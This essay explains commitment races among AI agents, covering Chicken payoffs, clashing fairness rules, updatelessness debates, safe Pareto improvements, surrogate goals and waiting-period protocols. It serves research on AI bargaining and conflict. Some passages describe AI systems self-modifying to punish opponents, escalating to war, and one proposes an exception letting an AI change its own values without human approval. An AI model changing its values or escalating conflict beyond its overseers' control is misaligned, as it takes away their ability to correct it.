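An agent can also learn about an opponent by thinking. If it reasons carefully about what a sensible opponent would do, it may conclude that the opponent has already committed, and then it has to yield. This gives it a reason to commit before it thinks about the opponent at all. If others can observe its thoughts, it can't falsely claim to have done so.

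An agent can also defend itself against another agent's commitment by refusing to observe it. In the game of Chicken, a driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver is blindfolded and can't see it happen. But if the steering wheel is already gone, the blindfolded driver can't see the need to swerve, and the cars may crash.

### The arithmetic of Chicken

Suppose each driver gets 3 for winning, 1 for yielding alone, and 2 if both yield. If they crash, each gets −10.

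| | Other yields | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Go straight | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

If an agent thinks the other will yield with probability *y*, committing to go straight is worth 3*y* − 10(1 − *y*), or 13*y* − 10. Yielding is worth 2*y* + (1 − *y*), or *y* + 1. Committing is better when

13*y* − 10 > *y* + 1,

which means that *y* must be above 11/12, or about 91.7%.

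An agent deciding whether to commit now or wait faces the same threshold. Here, *y* is the chance that the other agent hasn't committed and will yield once it learns of the commitment. An agent that waits gets 2 if the other also holds back and 1 if the other has committed.

An agent that puts *y* at 95% expects 2.35 from committing and 1.95 from holding back, so it commits. If the other agent believes the same, and neither learns of the other's commitment in time, they crash and each gets −10. Both calculated correctly, but each wrongly expected the other to yield.

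If the agents had accurate beliefs, crashes would be much rarer. The game has an equilibrium in which each agent goes straight one time in 12, so they crash once in 144 games. The danger comes from overconfidence about other agents, which is likely when an agent commits before learning about them.

A worse crash raises the threshold:

| Payoff from a crash | Chance of the other yielding must exceed |
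|---|---|
| −1 | 66.7% |
| −10 | 91.7% |
| −100 | 99.0% |
| −1,000 | 99.9% |

The risk of a very destructive conflict somewhat deters agents from committing early. It has less effect on an agent with little to lose, and none on an agent whose early beliefs are extreme enough.

Parfit's threat-ignorers also discourage commitments to aggression. If a crash has a payoff of −10, an agent has no reason to commit to aggression when it expects at least one opponent in 12 to ignore the commitment. But a threat-ignorer has made a commitment too, and it will crash with any agent that committed to aggression without knowing about the threat-ignorer's commitment.

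### Two fair rules that clash

Agents that only want to be treated fairly can also end up in a disastrous conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about commitment races and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

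These solutions are two standard rules for dividing the gains from a deal. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, and makes that fraction as large as possible. The two rules agree in symmetric situations but can disagree in others.

Suppose agent A's payoff, *x*, can be anything up to 100. Agent B can get 100 as long as *x* is no more than 50, but beyond that B's payoff falls to 200 − 2*x*. Without a deal, both get nothing.

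The product of the payoffs is 100*x* up to *x* = 50, where it reaches 5,000. After that it is *x*(200 − 2*x*), which falls. The Nash solution is therefore 50 for A and 100 for B. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them equal payoffs, because each could get at most 100. Solving *x* = 200 − 2*x* gives about 66.7 each.

| Rule | A gets | B gets | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
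| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 66.7 | 4,444 |

If each agent has committed itself to the rule that favors it, A insists on 66.7 and B insists on 100. But when A gets 66.7, B can't get more than 66.7, so they reach no deal. If both had followed the same rule, whichever it was, A would have received at least 50 and B at least 66.7.

Each agent could still have had good reason to bind itself beforehand. If A is willing to accept either rule, it can count on at least 50, so insisting on 66.7 is worthwhile if it thinks B is more than 75% likely to agree. For B, the threshold is two-thirds. Both rules are defensible, so neither agent has to be greedy to choose the one it did.

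If A and B had each been willing to accept one-seventh less than its rule prescribes, they could have settled on about 57.1 for A and 85.7 for B. But if others know that an agent will accept one-seventh less, they may all offer it exactly that.

### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent that appears committed. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one insists on $6 while the other considers $5 each fair. The second agent, if it follows Yudkowsky's approach, accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The greedy agent then expects slightly less than $5, so it would have done better to ask for $5, however early it committed.

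The same method would soften the clash between A and B. A believes 66.7 each is fair, so it would accept B's demand for 100 just under two-thirds of the time. B would then average slightly less than 66.7 and A slightly less than 33.3. They would fail to agree about a third of the time, which is far better than certain war but still a serious loss for two agents that sincerely want to be fair.

Kokotajlo agrees that agents worth calling rational would probably handle these cases safely, but he isn't confident that the AI systems people build will be like that. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) questions whether the policy would work even for very capable agents.

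The policy discourages greed only in opponents that take it into account when choosing their demands. An agent using it doesn't let an opponent's demand change its idea of what is fair, to avoid being exploited. DiGiovanni points out that the opponent may reason in the same way. The opponent may expect many agents to give in to a firm demand, and so commit to a large one without considering what this particular agent will do. In that case, refusing the demand hurts both sides without deterring anyone.

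The policy would also work if all sufficiently capable agents adopted it and agreed on what was fair, but DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect this. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model a situation differently or notice different evidence. There may also be no best way to bargain, because what works depends on the opponent. Agents that learned to bargain with different opponents could learn different methods.

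Yudkowsky has also suggested a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to compromise. Each agent starts from the deal it considers fair, then lists deals that are steadily worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. If it considers 100 each fair, it might accept 98 while the other gets 99, then 96 while the other gets 98. The two sides eventually reach a deal that wastes some value but is better than fighting, and neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness.

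DiGiovanni objects that an aggressive agent may refuse to take part. Suppose a hostile AI is confident that a friendly one will back down from a fight. If the hostile AI agrees to the procedure, the friendly AI no longer has to fear the worst kind of conflict and may demand more, so the hostile AI stays out. The friendly AI could promise not to raise its demand, but then it would have to prove what it would have demanded if the hostile AI had refused.

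### Learning and firmness

In 2024, Martín Soto argued that commitment races come from a trade-off that every agent faces. In Chicken, a cautious agent might plan to go straight if the other driver yields and to yield otherwise. This plan always avoids a crash, but an opponent that knows the plan can control what the agent does, and will go straight and win. The agent could instead commit to going straight whatever happens, but then it would crash into any opponent that had done the same.

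Soto extends this to facts that an agent can calculate. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging is replaced by the trillionth digit of pi, and the agent is asked to pay $100 if the digit is even. Before calculating the digit, the agent has the same reason to adopt a policy of paying as it had before the coin toss. If it learns that the digit is even and bases its decision on this, it won't pay. But knowing more mathematics is useful in many other situations. There is always more to learn, so an agent never clearly knows enough to fix its policy for good.

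An agent might try to avoid committing too early by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. Soto replies that this decision would depend on everything the agent had learned, so an opponent could still influence it. If the decision didn't depend on this knowledge, the agent would just be following a policy it had fixed earlier.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it can learn whatever it likes and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. In the example with pi, it can calculate the digit, see that it has lost, and pay anyway. It should want to remain ignorant only if someone punishes it for learning something.

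Soto agreed, and admitted that he had perhaps been unfair to describe updateless agents as scared to learn. He answered that the important question is whether an agent's later actions should depend on the information, which an updateless agent has to decide using its early beliefs. No single rule gives the right answer for all possible early beliefs. Two updateless agents with different early beliefs may therefore adopt policies that conflict.

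Soto's answer seems right. Yudkowsky's agent can safely look and see that the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel. But its policy for that situation still rests on an early guess about how often other drivers would throw out theirs.

DiGiovanni had made a similar argument the year before. If two updateless agents each refuse to let the other's demand influence them, they are again playing Chicken without seeing each other's move. He accepts that some forms of updatelessness would protect an agent from simpler mistakes, such as committing to one fair rule because it hadn't thought of another, but they don't remove its incentive to be firm.

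### Whether superintelligent agents would find it easy

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any person, would have little trouble with these races. The post considers agents so far apart that they can interact only by simulating each other. Its main argument is that such agents have no need to hurry, because each only has to commit before it simulates the other and can delay the simulation for as long as it wants to think. An agent must also commit before it has done so much computing that others can no longer simulate it, but that deadline is far off.

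In thought experiments, extremely simple agents often win these races. A rock with an ultimatum written on it can't be persuaded, so anyone who responds only to consequences gives in to the ultimatum. According to the post, something as simple as a rock has no real power unless a more intelligent agent created it, in which case others can treat that agent as the one they are bargaining with.

The post also proposes a way to limit the damage if commitments clash. Two agents decide what share of a pie to demand before looking at each other's demands. If each asks for 49%, both are satisfied. If each asks for 51%, each destroys whatever the other has above 49%. It then destroys another half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. The final share, *s*, satisfies

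*s* = 49 − ½(51 − *s*),

so each agent ends up with 47%. They have lost 6% of the pie instead of all of it.

If both demand *d*% and follow the same rule, each ends up with 200 − 3*d*:

| Both demand | Each ends up with | Total destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 66.7% | 0% | 100% |

The rule therefore works well only if the agents guess each other's demands fairly accurately, which the post expects superintelligent agents to do.

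The extra half-point penalty discourages greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70% at no risk. If the other agent asked for only 30%, the first would get the full 70%. If the other asked for 51%, the first would get 49%, the same as if it had asked for 49%. With the penalty, an agent that demands 70% when the other asks for 51% gets only 28%. Enforcing this also sharply reduces the other agent's share, from 30% to 9%.

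Within four days of publishing the post, its author had twice become less confident in it. In the first note, the author wrote that the solution depends on each agent being able to choose a commitment without accidentally imagining the other too accurately. The author still gave it a 75% chance of working.

The second note describes a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could add an exception to its commitment, under which it yields to any opponent that turned itself into a rock before realizing that others would make this exception. This rewards agents that become rocks without thinking the matter through, so an agent can still benefit from acting hastily. The exception may seem harmless because it doesn't reward agents that become rocks in order to exploit it. The author still thinks the pie rule could keep a small clash from turning into a disaster.

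A commenter on the post suggested a different solution. If an agent refuses unfair demands even from rocks, it punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, so fewer agents will make it. The post's author thought this explanation might be better than the original one, but was less sure that races would end fairly. The solution also requires agents to consider how others will treat them before they become rocks, which hasty agents may not do.

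Greater intelligence may help less here than with other problems. Soto points out that as a Go program improves, beating a human gets easier but beating a copy of itself doesn't. More intelligent agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a slightly larger share for themselves.

DiGiovanni adds that AI systems can gain enough power for their bargains to matter without being perfect bargainers, so they may face these problems before they can solve them. He also warns that agents won't necessarily avoid war just because it leaves both sides worse off, since an agent that doesn't know what the other will do can still think the risk is worth taking. The programs that cooperate by reading each other's code help most when both sides want the same outcome, such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and less in Chicken, where the sides want different outcomes.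 He still thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects mainly to overconfident arguments for that conclusion.

Kokotajlo also considers the reassuring argument that an AI foolish enough to commit in a hurry would fall for so many other bad arguments that it couldn't hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it.

### Whether selection favors early committers

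Any agents that commit too early may not last. All the evidence about commitment races, and about which agents would survive, comes from arguments and worked models, not from observing AI systems.

In a population playing the game of Chicken above, the first early committer gets 3 whenever it meets an agent that waits, while agents that wait get only 2 from each other. If agents meet at random and copy whoever does best, early committers spread until they make up one-twelfth of the population. Beyond that point, they crash into each other often enough to do worse than agents that wait. At one-twelfth, everyone averages about 1.92, slightly less than the 2 they would get if nobody committed early.

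Average payoffs can be misleading when losses compound. Suppose each point in the game is worth 10% of an agent's resources, so that a crash destroys everything it has. If opponents yield 95% of the time, an agent that always commits early expects to grow by 23.5% per encounter, compared with 19.5% for one that waits. After 20 encounters, early committers have on average 68 times their starting resources, compared with 35 times for agents that wait. But only 36% of the early committers have anything left, and after 100 encounters fewer than 1% do.

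Soto makes this argument by comparing updateless agents with gamblers who maximize their expected wealth. Such gamblers tend to go broke, while those who limit their stakes survive. But he notes that agents that always adapt to others may lose most of their resources to those that don't, and he thinks it is unclear which effect would be stronger. The answer may depend on whether one counts surviving agents or resources. If the two types in this example had started in equal numbers, the early committers would hold about two-thirds of all resources after 20 encounters, even though most of them would be gone.

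DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be unusual, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. He says evolution tends to favor a preference for fairness that treats both sides alike. But an AI system could have values very different from those evolution produces, and it might not mind the risk of conflict. He also doubts that selection would favor updateless agents in particular, because an agent that uses causal decision theory can commit whenever it sees a benefit, without becoming updateless about everything else.

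Ordinary training might produce the agents that early committers exploit. A value-based learner of the kind Bell and colleagues studied would learn to yield if it repeatedly played Chicken against an opponent that never swerved. A developer who tested the learner only against such opponents would see no crashes and might think it was safe. But an agent that reliably yields gives others a good reason to commit first.

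## Commitments that leave room for learning

Several proposals try to limit lock-in by fixing only the parts of an agent's policy that others need to rely on. Those parts depend on the bargain, and the hitchhiker's bargain is simple enough to work them out in full.

### What the driver needs

Suppose the hitchhiker promises to pay $1,000 in the city unless it later finds a good reason not to. A selfish agent has such a reason as soon as it arrives, so the driver can't rely on the promise.

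The driver can accept other kinds of exception. The hitchhiker might promise to pay her $1,000 unless its bank has failed or she robs it on the way. If the exceptions apply with probability *e* and the trip costs her $50, she gains on average by stopping if 1,000(1 − *e*) > 50, that is, if *e* is below 95%. But she must be able to estimate *e*, and the hitchhiker must not be able to cause the exceptions.

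| Part of the promise | Must stay fixed | May stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | At least $1,000 | Paying more, or in another form she accepts |
| Due date | On arrival | The route and the choice of cash machine |
| Exceptions | The list, and a judge other than the hitchhiker | New exceptions that she agrees to |
| Code | Whatever makes the payment or could stop it | Everything else, including the policy towards later drivers |

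These parts have to stay fixed from the moment the driver makes her forecast until she has her money. That takes a few hours if she judges the hitchhiker at the roadside. If she relies on a week-old copy of its code, that copy must already show that the hitchhiker will pay.

### Revising the prior

An updateless agent's prior beliefs may give a possibility the wrong odds or leave it out entirely, as when a board game player doesn't know one of the rules. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin asked what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a new possibility.

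A *closed-minded* agent keeps to its plan when it discovers a new possibility. An *open-minded* agent works out what odds it should have assigned to that possibility at the start. It then switches to whichever policy consistent with its past actions would have looked best with those odds.

In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who moves first and perfectly predicts her response. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other driver goes straight, and −10 if they crash. She plans to go straight whatever happens, because a driver who foresees this will swerve. But she hasn't considered that the other driver might be crazy and go straight regardless. This possibility occurs to her only when the other car keeps coming.

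Let *p* be the probability Alice should have assigned at the start to the other driver being crazy. A policy of always going straight was then worth −10*p*. Swerving whenever the other driver goes straight was worth −1, since even a normal driver would take advantage of that policy. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if *p* is above 10%.

This differs from ordinary learning. If Alice settles on 5%, she goes straight even though she can tell that this driver is crazy, and she crashes. A normal driver would have swerved. Judged from the start of the game, her policy was worth −0.5 and swerving was worth −1. Others can therefore rely on her to judge each policy from the start of the game, but they cannot rely on her to use particular odds. No rule for setting those odds has general support. One suggestion is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities, but critics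 reply that a new possibility may also affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other.

Others can also exploit an agent's willingness to revise its prior. If Alice would settle on 20%, a normal driver can go straight on purpose so that she thinks of crazy drivers and swerves. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy under its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They describe a variant that doesn't revise its plan when doing so would let others exploit it. In this game the variant always goes straight, which has an expected payoff of −2 under the revised odds, so Macé and colleagues prefer to accept some exploitation.

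Martín Soto, who described the trade-off between learning and firmness, thinks open-mindedness doesn't remove it and only picks out partial commitments that look good given what people now know about games. One reply is that if Alice knows a specific reason why an open mind will hurt her, closing it can be the open-minded choice, and if she knows of none, it is arbitrary to expect harm. Macé and colleagues list some possible reasons an open mind could hurt. An open-minded policy may take more computation or lead to beliefs the agent now rejects. It may also be harder for others to simulate, which would make it a weaker commitment.

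Soto seems right that the trade-off remains, since the exploited Alice is an example of it. But an agent that can correct its worst oversights is still better off than one that can't.

Keeping an open mind is less risky for the hitchhiker than for Alice. Suppose that during the ride it thinks for the first time of kind drivers, who pick up everyone, and it can't tell them from drivers who read it perfectly. If a share *a* of drivers are kind, a policy of paying was worth $999,000 from the start and a policy of refusing was worth *a* × $1,000,000. The hitchhiker would refuse to pay only if it decided that it should have expected more than 99.9% of drivers to be kind. If the fare were $500,000 instead of $1,000, the threshold would be 50%, so the driver would have more reason to worry about new ideas her passenger might have during the ride.

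### Learning from calculation but not from observation

Another proposal is for an agent to act on everything it calculates but remain updateless about what it observes. In counterfactual mugging, such an agent pays even after seeing that it lost the coin toss. If the outcome depends on a digit of pi instead of a coin, the agent refuses to pay once it has calculated the digit and found that it lost.

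Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, which should make commitment races less dangerous. It loses some bets about mathematics, but such bets may be rare. It could sometimes prepare for them by building another agent that will pay.

Soto objects that the line between observation and calculation isn't sharp. An agent that reads an answer off a calculator, for example, has both looked at a screen and learned some arithmetic. His more serious worry is that other agents may exploit an agent that responds to whatever it works out, as the human did in the integer game. The proposal would be safe if all agents refrained from this, but agents with different early beliefs may commit themselves before they reach such an understanding. The agent could bind itself to resist exploitation, but it would have to choose the binding before doing the calculations, when it knows very little.

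A hitchhiker of this kind pays any driver it can't simulate, because it learns only through observation that she has stopped. If it can simulate her, it doesn't get a ride, as in the "agent simulates predictor" problem. To get a ride from her, the hitchhiker has to ignore its forecast of her choice when deciding whether to pay, but it can use all its other calculations.

### Bargaining as before, with less at stake

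None of these designs prevents two agents from making incompatible commitments. A *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) limits the damage when they do. It is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained.

The example in Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, involves two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one:

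| | Armed, demands | Armed, holds back | Unarmed, demands | Unarmed, holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed, demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Armed, holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Unarmed, demands | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Unarmed, holds back | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army is better whatever the other country does, so both representatives do it. If both then demand the desert, the countries go to war and each loses 3. The countries trust their representatives' judgment, but they can't say how likely war is.

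Simply agreeing to disarm isn't safe, because it could leave one country worse off. Without armies, demanding the desert is always better than holding back, so both representatives would demand it and each country would get 1. Without the agreement, one country's representative might have won the desert, for a payoff of 2.

Oesterheld and Conitzer add a second instruction. The representatives must stay unarmed and also treat both demanding the desert as if it were worth −3 to each country. They now face the same choices and scores as two armed representatives, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, there is no war and each country actually gets 1.

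If each representative demands the desert one time in four, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country averages 0.75 with armies and 1 under the new instructions. Whatever the pattern of demands, each country's average gain is 4 times the probability that both demand the desert, so the new instructions can't leave either country worse off on average.

The argument assumes that the representatives ignore options that are always worse, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. It depends mostly on the second assumption, which could fail if representatives became bolder because they knew that nobody would die. Each country also has to make its instructions conditional on the other giving matching ones. Otherwise, one could send an army against an unarmed neighbor and get a payoff of 5. Programs that read each other's code can set this condition, and the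 result can be a program equilibrium.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, under their assumptions, deciding whether a game has such an improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. Fast methods do exist if the parties can create new options that lead to any payoffs the original game allows.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies SPIs based on promises, including promises to disarm, whose breach others can detect by watching the game, without reading any code. In the desert example, though, a neighbor could see an army but not how a representative scores the outcomes.

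A single agent may be able to achieve something similar with a *surrogate goal*, which Oesterheld proposed in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose an agent expects someone to threaten to burn down its warehouse. It changes itself to care slightly more about a worthless ornament than about the warehouse. Anyone who wants to extort money will now threaten the ornament, and if the agent refuses to pay, it loses nothing it originally valued. But the agent has to give in to these threats as often as it would have given in to threats against the warehouse, or the extortionist will threaten the warehouse instead.

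An SPI could help the hitchhiker haggle over the fare. Suppose the driver insists on $2,000 and the hitchhiker has bound itself to pay no more than $1,000. They could agree in advance that if they deadlock, the driver will drop the hitchhiker at the nearest telephone for the price of her petrol. Both would still have to haggle as if a deadlock meant death for the hitchhiker, because otherwise the hitchhiker would offer the driver less than before.

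A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) cannot replace the hitchhiker's promise to pay the driver. Once they reach the city, the hitchhiker's best outcome is to keep the money, so no change to that outcome could benefit them both.

### Whether agents would agree to renegotiate

Oesterheld and Conitzer's countries can't assign probabilities to what their representatives will do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) considers agents that have probabilistic beliefs, which may be wrong, and that submit programs able to read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their users. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get 0.

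A *renegotiation program* contains an ordinary program, called its default. It first checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, each follows its default. If one assistant's default accepts only slot 1 and another's accepts only slot 2, the two assistants could agree on slot 3 this way.

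DiGiovanni and colleagues show that renegotiation programs can turn any rule for replacing outcomes with better ones into a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). They also prove that each player is always willing to use some renegotiation program if the player is certain that nobody will punish it for doing so. Not being punished means that if the two programs fail to agree on an improvement, the other program treats the player as it would have if the player had used only its default program. The proof assumes that a player who expects the same payoff either way chooses to renegotiate.

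The players still have to propose the same improvement, which could restart the disagreement they were trying to settle. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program propose a set of outcomes that depends on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap.

Their main theorem concerns *efficient* outcomes, in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. They prove that players will be willing to use programs that guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff that player could get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example that payoff is 1, so neither user ends up with 0. Offering this much doesn't reward a stubborn opponent, because it gives the opponent no more than their worst efficient outcome.

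The theorem assumes the players are certain that nobody will punish them for adding these outcomes to their sets. It also assumes a continuous range of actions and a rule that never hurts anyone when the players add outcomes that are at least as good for all of them. The guarantee can't be raised in general, because players with some beliefs get no more than this minimum.

Knowing that this minimum exists could also make agents more reckless. In the earlier version of Chicken, an agent got 3 for winning, 1 for yielding alone, 2 if both yielded and −10 for a crash, so it went straight only if it thought the other was at least 91.7% likely to yield. Suppose both agents now expect renegotiation to replace any crash with 1 each, the lowest efficient payoff. If *y* is the chance that the other yields, going straight is worth 3*y* + (1 − *y*) and yielding is worth 2*y* + (1 − *y*), so going straight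 is better for any *y* above zero. Both agents therefore go straight and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had yielded.

An SPI guarantees an improvement only on the demands the parties actually bring to it, so it matters whether expecting an SPI makes them demand more. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes two conditions that agents might set before they take part. *Participation independence* means that an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side had not taken part. *Foreknowledge independence* means that an agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. The reckless drivers can meet the first condition, since each chooses without seeing whether the other will renegotiate. They fail the second because they would have been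 more careful if they had expected a real crash. Whether agents need to insist on the second condition is still an open question.

The agenda also lists assumptions in the program-game results that need more work:

- **Timing.** Agents commit independently of each other, so no agent can influence the others by announcing its commitment first.
- **Beliefs.** Agents expect that those who refuse to renegotiate won't bargain harder against those who are willing. But an opponent might use a crude test, such as whether an agent renegotiates at all.
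- **Verification.** Agents can check exactly how another program would have responded to different programs.

The existing algorithm also offers its minimum too freely, which encourages others to bargain harder. DiGiovanni thinks a conditional offer would solve this but hasn't confirmed it.

Agents or their developers could also rule out SPIs by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone, no one could approve a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. Surrogate goals may also work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, in which case it can't put off every decision until it has learned more. He expects AI systems to use SPIs by default, though he isn't overwhelmingly confident. He has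 found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs.

### Waiting periods and expiry dates

A simpler way to avoid clashes is to delay when a commitment takes effect. Under one proposed protocol, agents publish their commitments on a shared system that records the time, and each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed waiting period. Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and reveals the decision afterwards. An agent can make its decision depend on another's only if its own waiting period ends later.

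Suppose Alice and Bob play Chicken, with a payoff of −100 each for a crash, −20 for swerving and 10 for going straight when the other swerves. Alice commits to going straight, and Bob does the same a second later because he hasn't seen her commitment. Without a delay, they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can submit the decision "withdraw if Alice doesn't". If Alice stays committed, he swerves and loses 20 instead of 100, and if she withdraws, he still goes straight.

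The waiting period also gives Alice and Bob time to find a better deal. Bob might offer to pay Alice 1 and publicly call her the braver driver if both stop. She would then get 11 and he would lose only 1. The deal needs an extra rule that lets Alice's decision depend on Bob's later offer.

The protocol fails if agents can make binding commitments elsewhere. An agent could also give its decision to a trusted go-between, who would seal and submit it, so that others believe the decision before the waiting period ends. Sealing doesn't help against an opponent that can read code. If Alice can see that Bob's program never withdraws, she has a reason to withdraw first, so Bob again benefits from being stubborn. Similarly, DiGiovanni points out that if an AI system would drop a demand on meeting an incompatible one, others could exploit this by demanding more.

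The hitchhiker's waiting period must end before the driver takes a risk she can't reverse. The hitchhiker could publish a promise to pay any driver before it sets out across the desert. If it promises only when they meet, and the waiting period is an hour, a driver on a three-hour trip could pick it up at once and let it out if it withdraws. She would risk an hour's petrol, but the hitchhiker could no longer withdraw by the time it reached the city.

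An agent can also limit lock-in by letting its commitments expire. Kokotajlo imagined two AI systems going to war over rules of fairness they had adopted many years before they met. If those commitments had expired before the systems met, the two could have made new ones.

However, a patient opponent can wait for a temporary commitment to expire. In the earlier example of clashing rules, agent A insisted on a split that gave B 66.7, while B's preferred rule gave B 100. Suppose B expects A to accept B's rule once A's commitment expires. If the payoff loses 10% of its value to B with each year of delay, B will wait up to about 3.8 years. If it loses only 1% a year, B will wait up to about 40 years. An agent that wants to hold out against patient opponents therefore needs a long commitment, which brings back much of the risk of lock-in.

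The hitchhiker's promise can expire as soon as the driver has her money, since nobody relies on it after that. A fixed time limit would be worse, because the hitchhiker could fake an illness on the road and wait for the promise to run out. In other bargains, an agent may not know in advance how long others will need to rely on its commitment. It could commit to naming an end date by next year, but until it names one, others can count on the commitment only up to that deadline.
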